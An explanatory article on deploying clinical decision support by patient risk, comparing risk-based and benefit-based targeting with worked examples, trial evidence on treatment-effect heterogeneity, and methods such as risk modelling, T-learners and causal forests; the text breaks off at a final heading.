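# Risk-stratified deployment of clinical decision support: choosing the patients for whom it does most good

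## What does it mean to deploy decision support by risk?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. Examples include a pop-up about a drug allergy and a warning that a hospital patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Most of this software runs inside electronic health records, and it spread as hospitals adopted them. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) reports that fewer than 10% of US hospitals had electronic records in 2008. By 2015, after a 2009 law offered hospitals money to adopt them, 75% had at least a basic system.

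Hospitals often turn on a decision support tool for only some of their patients. Typically, a model uses the patient's record to estimate the risk of a bad outcome, and an alert appears only when this risk score passes a cut-off. This approach, called risk-based targeting, prioritizes the patients in most danger. It reduces the number of alerts, but whether it also directs help to the patients who would benefit most depends on how the score changes their care.

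### From the record to the patient

A hypothetical 68-year-old man is in hospital with pneumonia. Lying in bed raises his chance of a blood clot in the leg or lung. A daily injection of a blood thinner lowers that chance but makes bleeding more likely. A hospital tool scores every inpatient for clot risk and recommends the injection when the score is 5% or more.

The score depends on the record. If the man had a clot ten years ago and nobody entered it, his score will be too low. Wrong entries also cause false alarms. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026), a clinician says that records list itching from opioids as an allergy, so a warning appears at every new opioid order. Some patients have no usable data at all. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain,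 Wu and Wang, 2026) covers a glaucoma-screening study in which only 277 of 414 participants had images that the software could analyse.

If the model puts the man's risk at 10%, he is above the 5% cut-off and the eligibility rule allows the alert. Some other patients who will go on to have clots score below 5% and get no alert. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) illustrates how many patients a cut-off can miss. Its model predicts death within 30 days from the first six hours of intensive care. In one database, the top-scoring tenth of patients included 52% of those who died, so flagging only that tenth would miss the other 48%.

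The alert then has to reach someone who can act on it while there is still time. A doctor who helps design alerts told Khan and Schnipper about the problem of a warning that appears with the discharge order, five days after the critical test result it concerns.

Much of the loss happens when clinicians don't use the tool or override its advice. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, pooled 55 studies and found that clinicians used the tool on 34.2% of the occasions when they could have. Only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported use, so the figure for the rest is unknown. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode a blood-pressure alert for patients with chronic kidney disease 742 times out of 1,243. Their most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement, which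 is often the right thing to do, so an override is not always a failure. If the man's doctor accepts an alert but was going to prescribe the injection anyway, the alert changes nothing. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* (2021) allows for this by crediting a model only with what it adds to usual care.

After the order, a nurse has to give the injection and the man has to agree to it. Even then, he may be one of the nine in ten who would never have had a clot, or one of the few who get one despite treatment. A large improvement in care can therefore produce only a small improvement in outcomes. Tsang, Planner and colleagues (2026), in *Digital patient safety interventions in primary care*, cite an estimate that about 1% of medication errors lead to an adverse drug event. If so, a tool has to prevent about a hundred errors to spare one patient harm.

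### The basic measures

The examples in this table all use the same hospital, with invented figures.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | The probability of the bad outcome without the intervention | Of 100 patients like the man, 10 get a clot without the injection: 10% |
| Risk stratum | A band of patients with similar predicted risk | Everyone with a score between 8% and 12% |
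| Calibration | Agreement between predicted and observed risk | Of 200 untreated patients with a score of 10%, 20 have a clot |
| AUC | The probability that the model scores a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not | At an AUC of 0.80, the model gets the order right in 80 of 100 such pairs |
| Relative risk reduction | The share of baseline risk that the intervention removes | The risk falls from 10% to 6%: 40% |
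| Absolute risk reduction | Baseline risk minus the risk with the intervention | 10% − 6% = 4 percentage points |
| Number needed to treat | One divided by the absolute risk reduction | 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 patients per clot prevented |
| Return on intervention | Events prevented, or health gained, per unit of staff time, money or alerts | At five minutes per patient, one clot prevented for about two hours of work |

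A model can have a good AUC and poor calibration. If every score were halved, the AUC would stay the same because the order of the patients would not change. But a patient whose real risk is 8% would now score 4% and drop below the cut-off. *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures* (2014) recommends against using the AUC to judge whether a new predictor will be clinically useful, because the AUC does not capture the consequences of using the model.

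The difference between relative and absolute reduction matters even more for targeting. Suppose the injection reduces everybody's risk by 40%. For a patient whose baseline risk is 1%, the absolute reduction is 0.4 percentage points, so the number needed to treat is 250 and preventing one clot takes about 21 hours of staff time instead of two. This difference is most of the argument for targeting by risk, but the argument holds only if the relative reduction is similar at every level of risk.

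The number needed to treat also counts only people who receive the intervention, who are fewer than those for whom an alert fires. If a third of alerts lead to an injection, the hospital needs about 75 alerts to prevent one clot. Losses at successive steps multiply. If a cut-off catches 52% of future events, clinicians act 34% of the time and treatment removes 40% of the risk, the program prevents about 7% of all events. These figures come from unrelated settings and only illustrate the scale of the loss.

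### Why hospitals do not switch a tool on for everyone

Staff time is the most obvious limit. A doctor can order an injection in seconds, but some tools require a specialist nurse to visit or a senior doctor to review the case. In the intensive-care study, identifying 90% of the patients who died would have required flagging 37 of every 100 patients.

Unnecessary action also does harm. If the injection causes a serious bleed in one patient in a hundred, whatever their risk of a clot, then treating 100 patients at 10% baseline risk prevents four clots and causes one bleed, while treating 100 patients at 1% prevents only 0.4 clots and still causes one bleed. Analysts use a measure called net benefit to weigh unnecessary actions against useful ones.

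Clinicians also develop alert fatigue, ignoring alerts because there are too many of them. One earlier study that Khan and Schnipper cite counted 53,106 interruptive alerts a month on the inpatient side of a large academic health system, and estimated that they took about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is under five seconds per alert, which is hardly long enough to read one and think about it.

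In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied why clinicians ignore reminders, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting any given reminder. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeats for the same patient rose. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, so familiarity did not seem to be the cause.

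If clinicians miss alerts because they get too many, then removing low-value ones, for example with a risk cut-off, should help them notice the rest. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, and those who see more reminders may differ in other ways. They also cite an influential earlier review that found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

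Hospitals still keep adding alerts. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, people involved in approving alerts told Khan and Schnipper that their colleagues feared missing a case or being cited by the hospital's accreditor more than having too many alerts. One member of the information systems staff considered an alert really good if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time. The study is based on 22 interviews at one hospital, so it cannot show how common these attitudes are.

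### What decision support typically achieves

The standard reference is the 2020 meta-analysis by Kwan and colleagues, which pooled 122 controlled trials with 1.2 million patients. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, from 39.4% in the typical control group to about 45%. In the 30 trials that reported clinical endpoints, such as whether patients reached a blood-pressure target, the median gain was 0.3 percentage points.

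Results varied widely around those averages. Reported gains in recommended care ranged from 10 to 62 points in the top quarter of trials, and Kwan and colleagues could not explain most of the variation. Tools that combined two or more facts about the patient did only 0.9 points better than simpler ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Tsang and colleagues reviewed 74 randomised trials of digital safety tools in primary care, 59 of which included decision support, with a search up to June 2025. On medication-safety measures, such as avoiding inappropriate prescriptions, the odds ratio was 1.46 for all tools and 1.21 for decision support alone. An odds ratio of 1.21 would raise the 39.4% in the older review to about 44%, so the two reviews roughly agree. For adverse events, 12 trials gave an odds ratio of 1.17 in favour of the tools. If 10% of patients would otherwise have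 had such an event, about 8.7% would have one with the tools. Smaller trials tended to report larger benefits, which often means that disappointing small trials went unpublished, so the true effects may be smaller.

Neither review isolates the added effect of targeting by risk. Most trials in this field test prompts to follow a guideline. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) examined 106 trials, of which 84 tested such prompts. Only 46 of the 106 included a clinical measure in the primary outcome, and about 15% of the alert trials measured alert fatigue.

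Machine-learning tools have produced mixed results so far. Jain and colleagues found ten evaluations in primary care published through 2025. Some showed better detection or better care, but neither of the two trials that measured outcomes important to patients showed a benefit. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026), which looks at healthcare more widely, reports that systems hospitals built into the clinical workflow did clearly better than systems that delivered passive alerts.

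### Rose's two strategies of prevention

The choice between treating a few people and treating everybody is older than risk models. The classic paper *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) contrasted a high-risk strategy, which finds susceptible individuals and protects them, with a population strategy, which controls the causes that make a disease common and so lowers risk across the whole population.

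Rose saw advantages in the high-risk strategy. Patients and doctors are more motivated when there is a special reason to act, and scarce time goes to fewer people. If side effects are similar for everyone, the balance of benefit and harm is also better where the benefit is larger. His main objection was that most cases occur in people who are not at high risk. In a British heart study, men with both risk factors and signs of poor blood supply to the heart had a 22% chance of a heart attack within five years, against 4% for all men. Yet they made up only 2% of the men and had only 12% of the heart attacks. The pattern was even starker for Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had the lowest individual risk, 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all babies and so 51% of the affected ones. Mothers aged 40 and over had 13% of the affected babies.

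The same thing can happen in the invented hospital. Suppose 1,000 patients have a 10% risk of a clot and 20,000 have a 1% risk, so the small group will have 100 clots and the large group 200. Giving injections to the small group alone prevents 40 of the 300 clots. Extending them to the large group prevents another 80 but causes 200 serious bleeds. Rose also recognised that when each person stands to gain very little, a small harm can outweigh the gain. He cited a trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate, which seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though it caused only about one fatal complication per 1,000 people a year.

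### Three grounds for restricting a tool

In defending the high-risk strategy, Rose wrote of concentrating resources "where the need—and therefore also the benefit—is likely to be greatest". But the patients with the greatest need may not be those who benefit most. A hospital may restrict a tool because of the patient's risk, the patient's predicted benefit, or the model's unreliability for the patient's group. People often confuse these reasons, partly because they all lead to the same rule, an alert that fires for some patients and not for others.

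A woman on the same ward has a 15% risk of a clot but is already taking a blood thinner, so the alert can do almost nothing for her. A man with a 6% risk may benefit a good deal, because his doctors are busy with his heart failure and have not thought about clots. Ranking patients by predicted benefit instead of risk would put him ahead of her. To rank by risk, a hospital needs to know only how often patients have the event. Ranking by benefit requires an estimate of how much the alert changes that rate, which takes a comparison of similar patients with and without the alert.

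Reliability depends on both the model and the people it scores. A patient may be at high risk and could benefit greatly, but the score may still be wrong because the model performs badly for patients of that age or ethnic group, or at that hospital. Restricting a tool to the groups in which it has been shown to work well is called selective deployment.

A model can perform much worse in a new population, as the intensive-care model did in a second database. There, the top-scoring tenth of patients included 34% of the deaths, down from 52%, and finding 90% of the deaths would have required flagging 75 of every 100 patients, up from 37. The published figures imply similar death rates in the two databases, about 11% and 9%, so most of the gap comes from the model ranking patients less accurately in the second population rather than from its lower death rate.

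## Do patients at higher risk gain more from an intervention?

The argument for risk-based targeting is based on the fact that a patient's absolute risk reduction equals their baseline risk times the relative risk reduction. If an intervention reduces every patient's risk by the same proportion, those at highest risk gain the most, so a hospital that ranks patients by risk also ranks them by benefit.

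### A worked example

Take 10,000 invented patients in three risk strata, and an intervention that removes 25% of the risk in each.

| Baseline risk | Patients | Events without the intervention | Events prevented if everyone in the stratum is treated | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| 8% | 3,000 | 240 | 60 | 50 |
| 2% | 6,000 | 120 | 30 | 200 |

Suppose that staff have time for only 1,000 patients. If they take the top stratum, they prevent 50 events. If they choose 1,000 patients at random, they get about 100 from the top stratum, 300 from the middle and 600 from the bottom, and prevent only 14 events. Choosing patients by risk score therefore prevents more than three times as many events with the same staff time.

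In the second case, the patients and their risks are the same, but the relative reductions are 5% in the top stratum, 30% in the middle and 25% at the bottom. Giving 1,000 places to the top stratum now prevents 10 events, compared with 24 in the middle and 5 at the bottom, so the middle stratum is the best choice. Picking the highest-risk patients does slightly worse than choosing patients at random, which would prevent about 11 events. The score's AUC and calibration are the same in both cases.

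The relative effect doesn't have to be exactly constant, though. Patients in the top stratum have two and a half times the risk of those in the middle. If the intervention removes 30% of the middle stratum's risk, it has to remove only 12% of the top stratum's to achieve the same absolute reduction. The wider the gap in risk between strata, the more the relative effect can vary without changing which stratum benefits more.

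### What clinical trials show

In *Risk and Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, Kent, Nelson and colleagues reanalysed patient-level data from 32 large trials with 180,291 participants to see how much the relative effect varies in practice. Most of the trials tested treatments for heart disease and related conditions. For each trial, they built a model that predicted the outcome from patients' characteristics at the start, divided the patients into quarters by predicted risk, and compared the treatment effect across the quarters.

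In the published version of the analysis, Kent and colleagues report that, within a single trial, the outcome was typically 4.3 times as common in the highest-risk quarter of patients as in the lowest. The gap is wider when the outcome is rarer and the model is better at separating high-risk from low-risk patients. For an outcome that affects 10% of patients, they would expect a 13-fold difference with a model that has an AUC of 0.80.

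In the 18 treatment comparisons with a statistically significant overall effect, the relative effect showed no general trend with risk, but the absolute effect generally increased with it. The median absolute risk reduction was 4.7 percentage points in the lowest-risk quarter and 9.0 in the highest, so the number needed to treat fell from about 21 to about 11.

This is good evidence that risk is a useful guide to benefit, but it doesn't prove that relative effects are constant. Kent and colleagues found a statistically significant departure from a constant relative effect in only one of the 18 comparisons, but they call the constant relative effect "a useful convenience" and warn that trial results often fit a constant absolute effect just as well. If the absolute effect were constant, ranking patients by risk would achieve nothing. In at least one comparison, the lowest-risk quarter had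 the larger absolute reduction. The trials also left out most treatments that can cause the outcome they are meant to prevent, as surgery on the neck arteries can cause a stroke.

More recent analyses mostly agree, with some clear exceptions. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 analyses of trial data by baseline risk. In 23, the analysts reported that the treatment effect varied. Thirteen of these found a similar relative effect at every level of risk and an absolute effect that grew with risk, a pattern known as risk magnification. In five more, the relative effect was also larger at high risk, which strengthens the case for targeting by risk. But in three analyses only patients in the middle of the risk range benefited, and in two only those at the lowest risk did. The review covered only work that cited a particular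 set of methodological recommendations, so these counts are weak evidence of how common each pattern is in medicine.

In two trials, the absolute benefit was larger for patients at higher risk, although in one of them the relative effect may have been smaller for these patients. *Effects of icosapent ethyl according to baseline residual risk* covers 5,785 people with heart or artery disease who took part in a trial of a drug made from fish oil. The relative reduction was about 40% in the lowest-risk quarter and about 20% in the highest, although the trend could have been chance. The absolute reduction was still larger in the highest-risk quarter, at about 6 percentage points compared with about 4 in the lowest. *Integrated care in patients with atrial fibrillation* reports a constant relative effect in a trial of coordinated care for people with an irregular heart rhythm. The program lowered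 mortality by 3.3 percentage points in the lowest-risk quarter and 12.0 in the highest.

The benefit of metformin, a diabetes drug, rises even more steeply with risk. The one significant departure that Kent and colleagues found was for metformin, in the Diabetes Prevention Program trial. *The Effectiveness of Metformin in Diabetes Prevention* describes a separate reanalysis in which patients in the top quarter of risk received almost all of the benefit and those in the bottom quarter received none. Using a newer risk model on the same trial, *External validation and application of a machine learning–based model for diabetes progression* puts the number needed to treat with metformin at about 6 for high-risk participants and 67 for low-risk ones. For the lifestyle program that the trial also tested, the figures are 4 and 16. The same score separated patients by benefit much more sharply for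 the drug than for the lifestyle program, so a hospital can't assume that a score that works well for one intervention will work as well for another.

### Why risk and benefit come apart

Most of these trials tested a treatment. A decision support tool can help only the patients whose care it changes, and doctors may already be treating the sickest ones. Suppose a drug lowers every patient's risk of an event by 40%, and doctors already give it to 90% of patients whose untreated risk is 20% and to 40% of those whose untreated risk is 8%. Suppose also that an alert leads them to treat half of the rest. The alert would then prevent 4 events per 1,000 patients in the first group and about 10 per 1,000 in the second.

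Something similar seems to have happened with health insurance in Oregon. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes an experiment with Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people on low incomes. On average, coverage had no significant effect on blood pressure. A later analysis found that it did lower blood pressure for some people, who had previously spent little or nothing on healthcare. People who already had regular care had less to gain from easier access to it.

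Patients can also be too ill to gain much from an intervention. If a sepsis alert fires when several organs are failing, the patient is at very high risk of death, but antibiotics may no longer make much difference. An earlier alert for a patient with a lower risk score could do more good.

Some patients are at high risk of dying from something that the intervention doesn't treat. In *Competing risk and heterogeneity of treatment effect in clinical trials*, Kent, Alsheikh-Ali and Hayward (2008) argue that such competing risks are a separate reason for treatment effects to vary, especially in trials that include elderly patients and those with complex conditions. For example, a drug that prevents 30% of deaths from heart disease would lower a man's risk of death by 3 percentage points if his risk was 10%, all of it from heart disease. It would lower a woman's risk by only 1.2 points if her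 risk was 20%, with 4 points from heart disease and 16 from cancer.

Patients at higher risk may also have more side effects. The blood-thinner example assumed the same risk of bleeding for everyone, but old age and kidney disease can make both clots and bleeding more likely. In the three-stratum example, with a 25% relative reduction everywhere, the intervention lowers risk by 5 percentage points in the top stratum and 2 in the middle. If it also causes a harm as serious as the outcome it prevents in 4% of the top stratum and 0.5% of the middle, the net gains are 1 point and 1.5 points, so the middle stratum gains more.

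Finally, some interventions work only if the patient takes part. A follow-up call does not help a patient who never answers, and the problems that keep people from answering, such as unstable housing or depression, may also raise their risk. The best experiments on this point come from outside medicine.

### Evidence from customers and students

Companies often try to keep customers by predicting who is about to leave and making those people an offer. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) tested this practice in two field experiments. Choosing customers by their predicted response to the offer worked significantly better than choosing them by their risk of leaving, and those at highest risk were not necessarily the best targets. Ascarza concludes that some of these programs fail because companies make good offers to the wrong people.

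The experiment on student aid is easier to compare with a hospital program, because the researchers estimated what happens when only half the people can be served. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied text and email reminders to community college students in New York City who had not yet renewed their applications for federal financial aid. In 2017, a random half of 25,167 students got the reminders, which raised the share filing by the deadline from about 37% to 43%. The researchers then used these results to estimate the effect of reminding only half of all students, chosen in different ways.

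Sending reminders to a random half of the students would capture half of the total gain. Choosing the students least likely to file, which is the equivalent of risk-based targeting, captured less than a third. Choosing those with the largest predicted effect captured 68%. A simpler model captured about 75%. It predicted each student's chance of filing without a reminder, then estimated the reminder's effect by multiplying everyone's odds of filing by the same factor.

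That assumption helps explain why targeting by risk failed. Suppose a reminder multiplies the odds of filing by 1.3. A student with a 50% chance of filing goes up to about 56.5%, but a student with a 5% chance goes up to only 6.4%, and one with a 95% chance to 96.1%. The reminder makes the most difference for students whose chance of filing is near 50%. Athey and colleagues also found smaller effects among students who had dropped out by the time the reminders went out, many of whom presumably had little reason to apply.

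The same arithmetic helps explain why the student experiment and the clinical trials gave different results. When an intervention changes everyone's odds by the same factor, its absolute benefit is largest near a 50% risk and smaller on either side. The median event rate in the trials that Kent and colleagues analysed was 15%, so most patients were below 50%, where benefit rises with risk. In the student experiment, about 63% of the control group missed the deadline, so the students at highest risk were well above 50%, where benefit falls as risk rises. A hospital should be more wary of risk-based targeting when the outcome is common, as missed appointments are in some clinics, than when it is rare.

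An American employment program required unemployed people with the highest predicted risk of using up their benefits to attend job-search services or training. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe an evaluation in which predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. They add that an agency may still have moral reasons to put the worst-off first, but should defend the choice on those grounds instead of assuming it is also efficient.

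Liu and colleagues also repeat an example in which a prediction is enough. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a weather forecast, because they already know what an umbrella does in the rain. Some decision support is similar. If a tool prompts a doctor to order an effective treatment that the patient would otherwise miss, the drug trials are the better guide, and the highest-risk patients probably gain most. But a program of phone calls and coaching depends on what patients do next, so it is more like the student reminders, and targeting it by risk could be worse than choosing patients at random.

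The same problem can arise with medical treatments. In Inoue's analysis of a trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment, choosing patients by predicted benefit gave an estimated reduction in cardiovascular risk of 9.36 percentage points, compared with 1.65 when choosing those with a systolic pressure of 130 or more. The real gap is probably smaller, because the estimate relies on the same kind of effect model that Athey and colleagues used, and theirs exaggerated the differences between students.

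### A number needed to treat that comes from an assumption

Some studies report a large benefit in high-risk patients without treating any patients. *A multidomain early warning model for 12-month adverse outcomes in older adults* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used one Chinese hospital's records of 690 people aged 60 or over with at least two chronic diseases. Within a year, 146 of them had a bad outcome: an unplanned admission, repeated emergency visits, a new loss of function or death. A score based on seven facts about each patient divided patients into three groups with event rates of 7.4%, 23.8% and 51.7%.

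The researchers then projected the results of a program that none of these patients had received. Low-risk patients would get routine care, the middle group would get quarterly phone calls and advice on nutrition and self-care, and the high-risk group would get case management with monthly home visits. The projected number needed to treat was 5 in the high-risk group and 19 overall.

Those figures depend on relative reductions that the researchers chose after looking at published studies of similar programs: 45% for the high-risk group, 20% for the middle group and zero for the low-risk group. Multiplying 51.7% by 45% gives an absolute reduction of 23 percentage points, or a number needed to treat of 4.3, which rounds up to 5. If the program instead removed 5% of the risk in the high-risk group and 30% in the middle group, the numbers needed to treat would be about 39 and 14. The patients,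 the score and the recorded events would be the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which is right.

Zhou and colleagues tried other assumptions, and the number needed to treat in the high-risk group stayed between 4 and 6. But in every alternative for which they state the effects, the high-risk group has the larger relative reduction. They never tried a case in which that group responds less. They say that the projection does not prove effectiveness, and they cite a review in which case management did not consistently reduce unplanned admissions among older people.

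The overall figure of 19 also has problems. It comes from dividing all 690 patients by 37 prevented events, although 284 of those patients would get only routine care. Counting only the 406 who would get something extra lowers it to 11. The stated assumptions imply about 41 prevented events rather than 37, which would lower it slightly further.

A low number needed to treat also does not guarantee that staff time is well used. Preventing one event in the high-risk group means treating 5 patients, which takes about 60 home visits a year on top of the case management. In the middle group, it means treating about 21 patients, which takes 84 phone calls. A home visit takes much longer than a call, so treating the middle group might prevent more events per hour of staff time, even if every assumption were correct.

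The makeup of the score gives a reason to doubt that a single relative risk reduction applies to a whole group. A patient who is 75 or older (18 points) and was admitted to hospital in the past year (29 points) scores 47. A patient with malnutrition (21), depression (15) and chronic pain (12) scores 48. Their predicted risks are almost the same, but the program could treat the second patient's three problems and cannot change the first patient's age or past admission.

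## How can each patient's benefit be predicted?

To rank patients by benefit, a hospital has to predict how much the intervention will help each of them. It can check a risk score by waiting to see who has the event, but this doesn't work for a predicted benefit because the hospital never sees what would have happened to the same patient under the other choice.

### Why individual benefit is never observed

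Suppose the 68-year-old man with pneumonia gets his injection and has no clot. The injection may have prevented one, or he might not have had one anyway. Statisticians write Y(1) for his outcome with the injection and Y(0) for his outcome without it, and give each outcome a value of 1 for a clot or 0 for no clot. The effect on him is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the injection prevents a clot, 0 if it changes nothing and +1 if it causes one. His record contains only Y(1), so nobody can calculate the effect on him.

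Averages are easier. The conditional average treatment effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

where E means the average and X stands for the patient's recorded characteristics. In words, it is the average difference that the intervention makes among patients who share those characteristics. If 10 in 100 patients like the man have a clot without the injection and 6 in 100 with it, the effect is −4 percentage points. Reversing the sign gives the absolute risk reduction. The injection helps four of the hundred, but no one can say which four.

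The estimate also depends on which characteristics X includes. Adding kidney function might split the hundred patients into a group that gains 7 points and a group that gains 1. Each extra characteristic makes the estimate more specific to the patient but leaves fewer similar patients to base it on.

When the intervention is an alert, Y(1) is the outcome with the alert switched on, whether or not the doctor acts on it.

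### What trials and routine records allow

A randomised trial assigns the intervention by chance, so apart from the intervention, treated and untreated patients differ only by chance. An analyst can therefore get an unbiased estimate of the benefit for women over 70 with kidney disease, for example, by subtracting the event rate among those treated from the rate among those untreated. But even a large trial may include only a few dozen such women, which would make the estimate imprecise.

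Hospital records cover far more patients than randomised trials do, but doctors chose who got which treatment. Suppose they give a clot-preventing injection mainly to patients who look frail. Of 100 patients who get it, 12 have a clot, and of 100 who don't, 8 do, so the injection looks harmful. If the 100 treated patients would have had 20 clots without it, it prevented 8. This distortion is called confounding, and analysts can remove it only if the records contain whatever led doctors to choose the treatment.

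Inoue lists positivity among the other assumptions, meaning that every kind of patient must have had some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. Risk-based targeting tends to violate it. If a hospital has always shown an alert to patients who score 5% or more, and only to them, its records contain no high-risk patients without the alert and no low-risk patients with it, so the hospital cannot learn directly from those records whether its cut-off picks the right patients.

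Observational estimates can still be useful where practice varies. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* describes how to estimate effects by risk stratum from routine records, after adjusting for the recorded confounders. Its example compares two kinds of blood-pressure drug across three databases. Patients at low risk of a heart attack got a negligible absolute benefit from the choice of drug, consistent with the trials in the previous section.

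### Risk modelling

The simplest way to predict a patient's benefit is to use a risk score. The analyst groups the patients in a trial by risk score and estimates the treatment effect in each group, as in the reanalysis of 32 trials in the previous section. A new patient's predicted benefit is the effect estimated for the group that matches their score.

Another version replaces the strata with an equation. If h is the patient's baseline risk, expressed as the logarithm of the odds, and t is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, the model is

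log odds of the event = α + βt + γh + δht

The trial data determine the four coefficients, α, β, γ and δ. The coefficient δ lets the odds ratio change with risk, and leaving it out can badly distort the predictions. Suppose a treatment halves everyone's risk, so a patient at 90% gains 45 percentage points and a patient at 50% gains 25. A model that instead divides everyone's odds by three predicts the correct gain for the patient at 50%, but a gain of only 15 points for the patient at 90%.

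Risk modelling predicts the same benefit for any two patients with the same risk, even if they differ in what a program can treat, as the two older patients at the end of the previous section do.

Sometimes it isn't clear who belongs to the high-risk group. For example, a brain scan can reveal the early changes of Alzheimer's disease, but most patients have never had a scan. *Estimating Group Average Treatment Effects in High-Risk Populations with Unobserved Target Membership* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) proposed weighting each person by the probability that they belong to the group. For three invented patients with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% and estimated benefits of 6, 4 and 1 points, the estimate for the high-risk group is (0.9 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 1) ÷ 1.5, or 5 points.

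In simulations where the group's members were known, this method was about as accurate on average as two methods that classify each person as in or out of the group, and its estimates varied less. It assumes that among people with the same probability of belonging to the group, those who belong respond the same way as those who don't. When the researchers broke that assumption badly, the bias grew. The method estimates an average for a group or subgroup, so a hospital can't use it to decide which members to treat first.

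### Modelling the effect directly

Effect modelling looks for characteristics that change the treatment effect itself. The traditional method is a regression with an interaction term for each characteristic, which lets the effect differ between, say, patients with and without kidney disease. More flexible machine-learning methods include the T-learner and the causal forest.

A T-learner uses two outcome models, one trained on untreated patients and the other on treated patients. The analyst runs both on the new patient and subtracts the second model's predicted risk from the first's. If the first model predicts a 12% risk and the second 9%, the predicted benefit is 3 percentage points.

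The weakness is that each model is trained to predict the outcome, and neither is trained to make the difference between their predictions accurate. If the first prediction is 1 point too high and the second is 1 point too low, a true difference of 3 points is estimated as 5. The models may also use different patient characteristics. If only the model for treated patients includes kidney disease, kidney disease will appear to change the drug's effect, even when it just raises everyone's risk.

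Many analysts therefore correct the subtraction using each patient's actual outcome. In a trial that treats half of its participants, a treated patient with those two predictions starts at 3 points. The correction raises his figure to 21 points if he has no clot and lowers it to −179 if he has one. Neither figure is a sensible estimate for him, but if 9 in 100 such patients have a clot, the hundred figures average exactly 3. Analysts call this method doubly robust because the average is right if either the outcome models or the model of who gets treated is correct. They then train another model to predict these noisy figures from patients' characteristics.

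A causal forest builds thousands of decision trees. Each tree is built to split patients into groups with different treatment effects, whereas an ordinary risk-prediction tree splits them into groups with different event rates. In Inoue's hypothetical example, a tree has one group of women over 65, in whom treatment lowers adverse events by 3 points, and another of men with a systolic blood pressure below 140, in whom treatment raises them by 2 points. The forest combines the trees into one prediction for each patient.

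Searching through many possible splits for a tree will turn up some that look good by luck. Analysts guard against this with honest splitting, which uses one part of the data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effect in each resulting group. A forest is still hard for a clinician to read. Inoue describes a second step in which analysts fit one small tree to the forest's predictions, using familiar divisions such as age over 65, to produce a handful of groups that a clinician could recognise.

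### Choosing between risk and effect modelling

The most widely used advice on choosing between risk modelling and effect modelling comes from an expert panel, in *The predictive approaches to treatment effect heterogeneity (PATH) statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020). As Selby and colleagues summarise it, the panel recommended risk modelling whenever a trial shows an overall effect, using a validated risk model from elsewhere if one exists and otherwise building one from both arms of the trial. The panel recommended effect modelling when there is already good reason to think that particular characteristics change the effect. It advised using statistical methods that shrink chance findings and, if possible, testing the result on other patients. The panel urged caution with either approach if the trial found no overall effect.

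Researchers have often ignored the advice on effect modelling. Selby and colleagues found 41 effect-modelling analyses, which tested a median of 17 characteristics. Only 7 kept to a few characteristics with strong prior evidence, and only 10 tested their predictions on outside data. Twelve of the analyses used trials with no overall effect, and 11 of these 12 still claimed that the effect varied between patients. The reviewers found three of those 11 claims credible.

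Across all the trials, 87% of the claims from risk models were judged credible, compared with 32% of those from effect models. The gap is partly due to the criteria, under which a claim is more credible if it tests a single characteristic chosen in advance, such as a risk score. Still, a hospital should start out sceptical of a new effect model unless it has been tested on other patients.

A simulation study shows how much the choice depends on trial size. In *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials*, Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues (September 2026) simulated trials in which they knew every participant's true benefit. Six characteristics affected the outcome, the treatment effect or both. The researchers fitted both kinds of model and measured how far the predicted absolute risk reductions were from the true ones in new patients.

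| Trial participants | Which approach had the smaller error |
|---|---|
| 500 | Risk modelling in most scenarios, with no difference in the rest |
| 2,000 | Risk modelling in most scenarios, effect modelling in some |
| 5,000 | Effect modelling in about half, risk modelling in about a quarter, no difference in the rest |

Risk modelling did well even when its assumptions were wrong, probably because it estimates fewer coefficients. With 20 characteristics that affect both risk and benefit, it estimates 25, while a full effect model estimates 42. In a small trial, many of those 42 will mostly reflect noise. The median effect-modelling analysis in the review by Selby and colleagues had 2,294 participants, and at that size risk modelling usually did better.

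Risk modelling also had a larger advantage when about 12% of participants had the outcome than when half did, and many of the outcomes that hospitals try to prevent are uncommon.

Effect modelling did better at 2,000 and 5,000 participants when one characteristic changed the treatment effect without affecting baseline risk. Philipona and colleagues think such characteristics are very rare in practice, which may be true of drugs but seems less likely for alerts. Two wards may have the same clot rate, yet the one where doctors routinely dismiss pop-ups may benefit far less from the tool. The simulation tested only regression models, so it doesn't show whether a causal forest would have done better.

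### How to check a ranking

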